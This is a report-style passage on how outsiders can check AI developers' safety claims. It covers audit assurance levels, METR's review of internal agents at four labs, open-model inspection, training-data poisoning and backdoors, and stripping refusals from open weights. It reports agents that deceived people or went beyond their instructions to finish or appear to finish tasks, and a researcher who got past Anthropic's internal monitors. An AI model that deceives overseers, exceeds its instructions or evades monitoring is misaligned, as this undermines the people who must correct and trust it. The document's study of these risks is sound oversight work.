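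Selective publication can mislead even if every published sentence is true. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true factor was probably lower but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

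A test result can also stop applying when the product changes. A commercial model runs with filters, instructions and tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a modest change to any of these can alter how easily people misuse it. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop doesn't confirm this, because it could mean that the filters blocked fewer harmless requests or that they let more dangerous ones through. A reader would need to know how many harmful requests got past each version.

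Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, which makes their conduct in real use harder to predict.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose a lab sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If a model fails to refuse a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% failure rate would therefore pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

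Statisticians usually express this as a 95% confidence limit, roughly three divided by the number of trials. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, and at that rate a million such requests would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that would allow in a million requests |
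|---|---|---|
| **30** | About 10% | 100,000 |
| **300** | About 1% | 10,000 |
| **3,000** | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| **30,000** | About 0.01% | 100 |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive once it is on sale. A lab that tries 300 rewordings of one question learns much less than a lab that tries 300 different questions.

People who want to misuse a model also keep trying until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a low failure rate is less reassuring if one success could do great harm. The lab then needs other protection, such as spotting and blocking users who keep trying.

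### How much access outsiders get

Anyone with an ordinary account can check some of a lab's claims by asking the product questions and publishing the answers. But the filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and the company may change the product the following week. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025.

A lab can give selected testers an unreleased model, several versions of it, or a version without its usual safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if they failed. Testers can learn more if they also see the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may reveal why it behaved as it did. If they have the weights, they can examine the model's internal calculations or fine-tune it.

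None of this shows how the company makes decisions. To learn that, an assessor needs incident reports, records of how the company used its computers, and minutes of the meetings where managers approved a release. Interviews with staff can reveal whether they follow the written rules. An assessor who tests only the main product could miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally, or poor security around the weights.

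Outside evaluators usually need the developer's consent to test a closed model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve published METR evaluations of OpenAI or Anthropic models, all done in partnership with the developer. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Alibaba models without the companies' involvement because the models' weights were public.

### Four levels of assurance

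An "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of outside testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor has independently checked a company's claims. They designed the levels for closed models.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months. Tests of several versions of one system, some private documents and a few interviews | Most of the company's statements, including that its practice matches its documents and that it is hiding nothing |
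| **2: moderate** | At least several months. Partial access to the models' internals, wider records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| **3: high** | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
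| **4: very high** | Continuous. Several independent teams, records that reveal tampering, and inspections without warning | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography |

The first two levels differ in what an auditor could conclude. At level 1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might also have repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. Level 2 should catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but a company could still hide an entire training run.

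Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of practice at the time, because even the best outside reviews were short, covered one system and relied heavily on what the company told the reviewer. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first to reach that level. The report covered *sabotage*, the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer. Most assessments fell below level 1. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

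Level 3 is out of reach partly because an auditor would need to know about every large training run. That requires reliable records of what each of the company's computers was doing, and nobody yet has a good way to produce them. The auditor would also need full access to the models without making them easier to steal. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an assessor run tests while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

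Level 4 would require even stronger tools, including chips that can generate proof of what they have run, and inspectors would have to test some of the hardware to destruction to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon, but they were very uncertain. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Frontier labs spend billions on computing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

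Several of the paper's contributors work for groups, including METR, that assess or insure AI companies and would benefit if audits became common. Readers who doubt the case for more auditing can still use the levels to ask what auditors left unchecked when they reached a favourable verdict.

### METR's review of four companies

METR ran the main trial of deeper access in early 2026 and published it in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also supplied private information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored that use, and how fast the models were improving.

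METR examined whether AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies. It defined this as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. To judge the danger, it considered whether the agents could start one, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR judged the agents' ability from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and at acting without being noticed. When METR looked at motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial tests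 in which an agent had done something extreme to gain lasting power.

The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but people or agents could disable or fool some of it. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher had an advantage over current models, because Anthropic can read a model's chain of thought but nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes. If Anthropic had been reading those notes, it would have caught the plan almost immediately.

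METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months as the models improved, so the second conclusion applies only to models from early 2026.

The companies had considerable influence over what the public learned, though less than in METR's earlier work. They could not veto the final report, but each could remove private information about itself. METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left.

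METR acknowledged that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it had resisted only some of the redactions, avoided prominent comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. The report therefore cannot show which of the four companies was safest.

METR also could not verify everything the companies told it. For example, its confidence in monitoring came partly from the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models to make their reasoning look readable. If those statements were false, METR would have less reason for that confidence. METR said it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

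### A closer look at Anthropic

METR looked more closely at Anthropic for about 11 weeks between August and October, in the study that found the company's pace had roughly doubled in a year. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimate covers only well-defined tasks and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

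The work included some of the extended access and interviews that Brundage and colleagues expect at level 2, but METR was studying one question, not auditing the company's safety as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on hidden material. Outsiders therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which is better than undisclosed redaction, but they cannot check the reasoning.

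METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic's public risk report is good evidence of its independence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The question of who should pay auditors, discussed later, matters because payment can affect their independence.

### Government testing before release

Government institutes also test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. These fixes are some of the clearest evidence that outside testing can make a model safer. Some of these institutes have also seen chains of thought and internal documents that most outside testers do not see.

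A government institute does not depend on a lab's business to survive, and its staff may be able to examine secret information about weapons that a private tester could not. But participation was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field, so a developer could avoid the test or limit what the institute saw. Governments also struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. A card that names a government tester shows that someone outside the company examined the model, but readers still need to know what the institute found and whether it was free to publish it.

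### Which secrets an auditor can keep

Labs have good reasons for secrecy besides hindering thieves and competitors. A detailed account of a safeguard can help someone get around it, and publishing how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could be dangerous.

Confidential auditing answers much of this, because an auditor can examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. Companies already let outside accountants read their private records, and firms considering a merger often use separate teams to examine each other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the company's offices on computers the company monitors. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. For the most sensitive projects, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames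 for unreleased models.

Confidential auditing works best for dangerous details, since qualified experts can check a lab's biology tests without publishing them. It also works for most trade secrets, though labs may worry that an auditor who visits several companies will carry ideas between them. Security is harder when the auditor needs the model's weights, because every additional person or computer with access creates another opportunity for theft. A lab can reasonably refuse to send out copies of its weights, but it could let auditors test the model on its premises.

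Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving Anthropic's progress would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster. These are good reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but Anthropic could still show it to a second assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that would receive auditors' unredacted reports at level 3, so that the public would not have to rely on one auditor's judgement.

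## Check an open project's safety claims

An auditor needs a closed lab's permission to examine it, and the public then has to trust the auditor's summary. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine a fully open model without permission, but openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

The table lists four checks, what each requires, and how each applies to Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 32B. Olmo 3 is a fully open family of models that Ai2 released in November 2025. Qwen 3 32B is an open-weight model from Alibaba, similar in size to the larger Olmo 3 model.

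| Check | What it requires | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirm what the developer published** | The release itself | Weights, data, code, training logs and versions from each stage of training | Final weights, without the training data or an earlier version |
| **Rerun the safety tests** | Weights and the test questions | Possible | Possible |
| **Search the training data** | Data | Possible | Impossible |
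| **Compare stages of training** | Weights from each stage, plus data and code to find what caused a change | Possible | Impossible |

### Confirm what the developer published

A reader should look for the project's files instead of relying on the developer's description. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) links to the model's weights, the mix of about 6 trillion tokens used in the first stage of training, the examples used in later stages, the code and the training logs. The team also publishes *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

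These files show choices that nobody could learn from the weights. In the first round of fine-tuning, Ai2 trained the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, which reasons before it answers, on about 2.27 million examples. About 90,000 of them, or 4%, came from collections meant to teach safety. Ai2 used DeepSeek's R1 to write the answers to these safety prompts, so Olmo may have learned from R1 which requests to refuse.

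Few well-known releases would pass this first check. None of the sixteen that Mozilla examined described its data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent model, which is what the definition of open source AI requires. More detailed disclosure is possible, since some developers, including Ai2 and the Swiss consortium, publish their data.

A company can publish this much too. The chipmaker AMD released a model in September 2026 with its training code, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). AMD trained the model on its own chips and, like Nvidia, has a commercial reason to help others build models.

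### Rerun the safety tests

This check needs only the weights and the test questions, and a good personal computer can handle the smaller models. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes running two versions of Olmo 3 on his own machine, the larger of which was an 18-gigabyte download.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the smaller Olmo 3 Think model had an average safety score of 70.7 out of 100 over three runs. Someone who repeats the tests should expect a slightly different number, because the model's output is partly random. A gap of ten points would need an explanation, such as different instructions to the model or a different way of scoring its answers.

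An outsider can ask other developers' models the same questions. In Ai2's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 68.3 and its Qwen 3 VL 8B scored 82.9, while OpenThinker3, from another open project, scored 31.6. Publishing everything makes a safety claim easier to check, but it doesn't make the model safer. By this measure, the safest of these four models was Qwen 3 VL 8B, whose training data Alibaba keeps secret.

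Refusal tests are also a poor measure of what a determined user could do with an open model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that before each release, the Swiss consortium makes a copy of the model with its tendency to refuse removed, tests what that copy can do, and gives it to outside evaluators. Anyone checking another open model should do the same, since a model with a high refusal score may still have a dangerous ability.

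The consortium uses only three of its safety tests to guide training and keeps the rest for checking the result, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. People also review every release candidate and can block its publication, though it helps to ask which findings would lead them to do so.

### Search the training data

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training. Developers try to prevent this by removing training examples that resemble test questions. For the later stages of training, Ai2 split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens. If at least half of these runs also appeared in a training example, Ai2 removed the example.

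This filter catches copies but can miss paraphrases. A question of 27 tokens contains 20 runs of eight. If someone changes the 8th, 16th and 24th tokens, every run contains a changed token, so none match, even though 24 of the 27 tokens are the same.

Outsiders found that this kind of problem was common in Olmo 3's training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the data contained many items with the same meaning as test questions, despite Ai2's strong efforts to remove duplicates. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a realistic number of such items, the models improved on unseen questions from the same test. In controlled experiments, scores on one reasoning test rose by up to 22 percentage points while scores on a comparison test stayed flat.

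These experiments measured reasoning and coding, but a safety test could have the same weakness. A model might learn to refuse the kinds of questions in a well-known test and still answer dangerous questions written in another style.

Some researchers rewarded Qwen models for the wrong things during training and found that the models still improved at mathematics. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions. Nobody outside Alibaba can search the training data to find out, which Ettinger and colleagues give as a reason for publishing their own.

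The data may also contain harmful material, such as instructions for making weapons or text planted to corrupt the model. Willison cites an Anthropic study in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents would make up about one in every 24 million tokens in a training set the size of Olmo 3's. A person would be very unlikely to come across them by chance, but a computer could search for suspicious recurring phrases.

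The tools for such searches are still crude. Ai2 offers one that looks for passages in the training data that match a model's answer. When Willison asked Olmo for his biography, Olmo named the wrong employer, and none of the passages the tool highlighted related to him. The tool searched for exact phrases, so it could not find the source of an idea that the model had paraphrased.

### Compare stages of training

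Checkpoints let an outsider see when a model became safer or less safe. The average safety score of the smaller Olmo 3 Think model rose from 65.8 after its first round of fine-tuning to 67.7 after the second and 70.7 after the third. But an average can rise while one safeguard gets weaker, and researchers have found examples of such weakening in the Olmo family.

They found it in *preference training*, the second of those rounds. The model receives pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and learns to produce answers more like the better one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined the 378,341 pairs that Ai2 used for an earlier model, OLMo 2. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used another model to grade them. Training on these pairs made OLMo 2 more willing to obey a harmful request if the request also contained an irrelevant instruction. The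 researchers traced the change to particular pairs and retrained the model with those pairs removed or relabelled, which reduced the behaviour by 63% to 78%.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a similar problem in the preference data for Olmo 3. Preference training improved the model overall but made it more likely to help with harmful requests presented as fiction or as hypothetical questions (Ai2, 2026). In some pairs of answers, the one that encouraged the model to go along with a harmful request was marked as better than the one that discouraged it. Goodfire also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that people would be unlikely to test for.

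Goodfire notes that the people who built this data were trying hard to make good models, so the flaws don't suggest carelessness. A closed lab could have made the same mistakes, and outsiders might have noticed the behaviour but wouldn't have learned its cause. Ai2 and Goodfire both benefit from this story, since Ai2 promotes open models and Goodfire sells tools for understanding them. But other researchers can check their claims by downloading the pairs and repeating the work.

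A developer could publish one dataset and train on another, or add data it doesn't disclose. An outsider can test for this by starting from one of the developer's checkpoints, repeating the next stage of training with the published data and code, and comparing the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because small differences between computers affect training, but a large difference would be suspicious.

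A well-funded university group can afford to repeat a late stage of training. Ai2 used 32 chips for preference training of the smaller Think model. Repeating all of the training is much harder. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 56 days on 1,024 chips and cost about $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research that produced the recipe, which an outsider would not have to repeat.

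### What companies disclose about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly study by researchers at several American universities, scored 13 companies on how much they reveal. Its 100 indicators include whether a company discloses the size of its training data and whether it lets outsiders test a model before release. Publishing the weights satisfies only one indicator, so an open-weight developer that reveals nothing else would score very low.

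The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because of stricter indicators and a different set of companies. Without the four companies that the index scored for the first time, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies also became more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

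The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 on the index, while the eight with closed models averaged about 35. That lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs, which scored 66. The other three open-weight developers scored below the closed developers' average, with DeepSeek at 32, Meta at 31 and Alibaba at 26.

IBM and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to other businesses, which may explain more of the difference than openness does. The table groups the companies by customer and gives approximate averages of the scores that Wan and colleagues report.

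| | Open-weight flagship model | Closed flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sells mainly to businesses** | 81 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55 (Writer, Amazon) |
| **Sells to consumers, or to both** | 30 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Among companies that sell to consumers, or to both consumers and businesses, open and closed developers scored almost the same. Business customers may demand more information because they have to satisfy their own lawyers and regulators. The gap between companies that sell mainly to businesses and the rest is widest for the data, computing and labour that go into a model, where Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the business sellers earned about five times as many points. But each of the top cells contains only two companies, so IBM's score alone could account for much of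 the pattern.

A company's effort also affects its score. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did better, while the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index covers only companies, so it doesn't score Ai2, EleutherAI or the Swiss consortium. It also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing poor practices in detail.

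It found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, a problem that outsiders were able to investigate in Olmo 3. It also found that only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it and gave outside parties, such as auditors, access to it. A company that cannot publish its data for legal or commercial reasons could at least let auditors see it, as IBM did.

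### Whether many eyes make a model safer

Supporters of open software have long argued that many people looking at a program will find its flaws sooner than a few will. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists at the Columbia Convening to apply this idea to AI. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the meeting's conclusion that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many groups build their own safeguards, and bringing more cultures into decisions about what counts as safe.

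Some of their reasons are practical. A closed service may hide the probabilities behind a model's answers, which testers need for some standard measures of accuracy. Companies that run an open model themselves control all its safeguards, and a supplier cannot change the model without warning. Mozilla promotes open models and helped pay for the meeting, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but people from Google DeepMind also took part.

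The participants also acknowledged large gaps. They found few safety tests for images or languages other than English, and weak defences against attackers who hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Many developers who use open models also have to assemble their own filters, while most closed services include some. Publishing a model does not by itself fill these gaps.

The history of LAION-5B supports both sides. In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION published this list of more than five billion links to captioned images, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on part of the list. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. They could not legally look at such images, so they compared digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse material.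 They found more than 3,200 suspected entries, and child-protection groups confirmed about 1,000 of them.

LAION took the list offline at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after child-protection groups and the Stanford researchers helped it remove 2,236 links. The Stanford team could do this only because the list was public. If a closed company had collected the same images, the public might never have known, and the company would have had less reason to clean its data.

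But the list had been public for 21 months by the time of the Stanford report. People had already downloaded it and trained models on it, and LAION could not make them delete their copies or their models. Millions of people could have examined the list, but very few had the technical skill, legal standing and access to fingerprint databases needed to check it. LAION could have asked the same specialists to check the list before publishing it, so this case supports early access for experts at least as strongly as it supports full publication.

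Finding a flaw is also easier than repairing it. When users and outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered people and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The GPT-4o case also shows that many people can find faults in a closed model if the faults appear in ordinary use.

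### Flaws that inspection can miss

Some flaws do not appear in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion possible phrases, so a tester who tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes the general point that tests cover a tiny sample of what a model might face, so passing them supports a prediction about its future behaviour but cannot guarantee it. The paper says this applies to public models as well as closed ones.

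A researcher with the weights can also study a model's internal calculations, which is known as *interpretability* research. In principle, this could reveal a hidden behaviour even if the researcher doesn't know the phrase that triggers it. Researchers test these methods by planting behaviours in models and checking whether the methods detect them.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes a test of this approach on a small version of OLMo 2. The researchers planted harmless quirks, such as a habit of mentioning Italian food or a false belief about baking. For each quirk, they trained one version of the model by mixing altered examples into its ordinary preference training, where they made up about 1% to 2% of the data, and another by adding the quirk in a separate round of training afterwards. The results of interpretability methods depended strongly on how the researchers had planted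 the quirk. A method that finds an artificial quirk may therefore miss a behaviour that arose during normal training, or one that a skilled attacker hid there.

Open training data also lets investigators search for the documents that planted the behaviour, though they may still fail if the attacker wrote each document differently. Someone who has only Qwen's weights cannot do this search.

### Safety research by labs and universities

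Open models are also useful for research that improves safety elsewhere, so a fair comparison should include what each side discovers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by leading companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and leading universities, such as Stanford and MIT. It sorts those on safety and reliability into eight categories.

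| | All papers on generative AI | Papers on safety and reliability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | 3,140 | 438 | 14% |
| **Companies** | 1,272 | 255 | 20% |

The universities published more safety papers, but the companies devoted a larger share of their published work to safety. This is some evidence against the view that profit-seeking labs neglect safety research. But companies choose what to publish, so a high share could mean they release their safety work and keep their other research secret. The figures also don't measure how much money or computing power each side used, or whether the papers made any model safer.

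Companies concentrated their research on testing models and on *alignment*, making a model behave as its developers intend. They published little about harm after release and almost nothing about the safety of AI agents, even though the use of agents was growing rapidly. Testing and alignment also help to make a better product, while research on harm after release might embarrass the company that pays for it. The count ends in March 2025, before much of the recent work on agents, so the gap may have narrowed since.

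Comparing universities with companies is also a poor substitute for comparing open with closed research. University researchers often study closed models through the same paid services as everyone else, and companies sometimes publish tools that anyone can use. For example, Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. François and colleagues expect the release to benefit safety research in the long term.

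With open weights, researchers can run experiments that a paid service usually doesn't allow, such as changing a model's internal calculations to see how its behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But they add that weights are not enough. For instance, researchers struggle to compare models to find out whether removing dangerous material from training data works, because developers often don't say how much they removed.

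Researchers can answer more of these questions with fully open models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied whether training data about AI misbehaving makes models misbehave, and used Olmo 3's published recipe for most of its fine-tuning. Another team traced some of a model's abilities back through its entire training dataset, work that Ai2 says had mostly been done inside large labs until then. In November 2026, Ai2 released five small models, with checkpoints saved throughout training, for studying how abilities develop as models grow.

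Labs can still do work that independent researchers cannot. They can study their most capable models months before anyone else and see how millions of people use and misuse their products. They can also test safeguards under real conditions, as Anthropic did when it let a METR researcher try to get past its internal monitors. Olmo 3 is much smaller and less capable than a frontier model, so a finding about Olmo may not hold for Claude or GPT, and only the labs or outsiders they give access to can check whether it does.

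## Ask whether safeguards still work after release

When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model already in use, a closed lab has several ways to respond. A publisher of open weights has very few, so it has to do most of its safety work before release.

### What a developer can still do

| After release | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Block harmful requests** | Can filter what users ask and what the model answers | Can filter only on its own service, and anyone with a copy can run it without filters |
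| **Watch for misuse** | Can monitor use and compare suspicious accounts | Cannot see how people use their copies |
| **Ban a user** | Can close the account | Cannot stop someone who has a copy |
| **Repair a flaw** | Can change the model for every user at once | Can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it |
| **Withdraw the model** | Can switch it off | Can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |

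A model's trained refusals stay in its weights when someone downloads it, but Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The researchers think enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome. When they wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than 3 million downloads a month, far too many for anyone to trace.

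The permanence of open weights also has advantages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, notes that users can run an open-weight model privately and build on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. A hospital that has tested one version can keep using it.

Some developers now delay publishing a model's weights, a step they cannot reverse. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai was holding back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model until it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If a developer offers the model through its own service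 during the delay, it can look for misuse while it can still change the model or cancel publication.

### How much one release adds

A developer's estimate of the marginal risk of publishing weights depends heavily on what the developer counts as already available.

In this invented example, people attempting a harmful task succeed 46% of the time with a new open model, 43% with existing open models, and 30% without AI. The new model therefore raises the success rate by 3 percentage points compared with existing open models, and by 16 points compared with no AI.

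Both figures are correct. The 3 points are the effect of this one release, because the existing open models would still be available if the developer withheld its own. The 16 points are the effect of open models as a whole. A developer deciding whether to publish has good reason to use the 3-point figure, but a government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the 16-point one.

If five developers in turn each release a model that adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, the rate rises from 43% to 58%, yet each developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

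A closed model is a more doubtful baseline because the lab keeps its safeguards on. Suppose people would succeed 50% of the time with those safeguards off, so that the new open model seems to add nothing. That comparison is fair only if attackers can regularly get past the safeguards.

The percentages also depend on who is attempting the task, since a model might help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker they assume before testing. The description would cover technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without it, two developers could report different risks for similar models only because they imagined different attackers.

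### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI estimated marginal risk in this way before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous someone else could make the model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attack, they trained a copy of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer security.

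For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology they also used three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web access. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

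The extra training made little difference on computer security tasks. The altered model never outperformed o3, and neither could break through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

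The comparison with other open models probably overstates the marginal risk, because OpenAI gave the harmful training only to its own model, and R1-0528 or Kimi K2 might have improved as much with it. But the study may understate what gpt-oss could do for a real attacker, since Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring in biology than it seems, because o3 was not the most capable closed system available. OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High" in that area.

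Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured the model against a standard that keeps changing, used its own framework and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's tests partly answer the last objection, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. Petropoulos and colleagues also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's study therefore deserves credit as well as criticism, because it gave outsiders methods they could dispute.

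Wallace and colleagues themselves warned against relying on marginal risk alone. They thought even small open models might eventually reach "High" if progress continued at the same pace.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Further training can easily remove a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. A developer could instead try to prevent the model from learning it. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

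In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively and got a much better result. The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first searched every document for terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the team removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

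The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They did no better than chance on one of the two main tests of knowledge related to biological threats.

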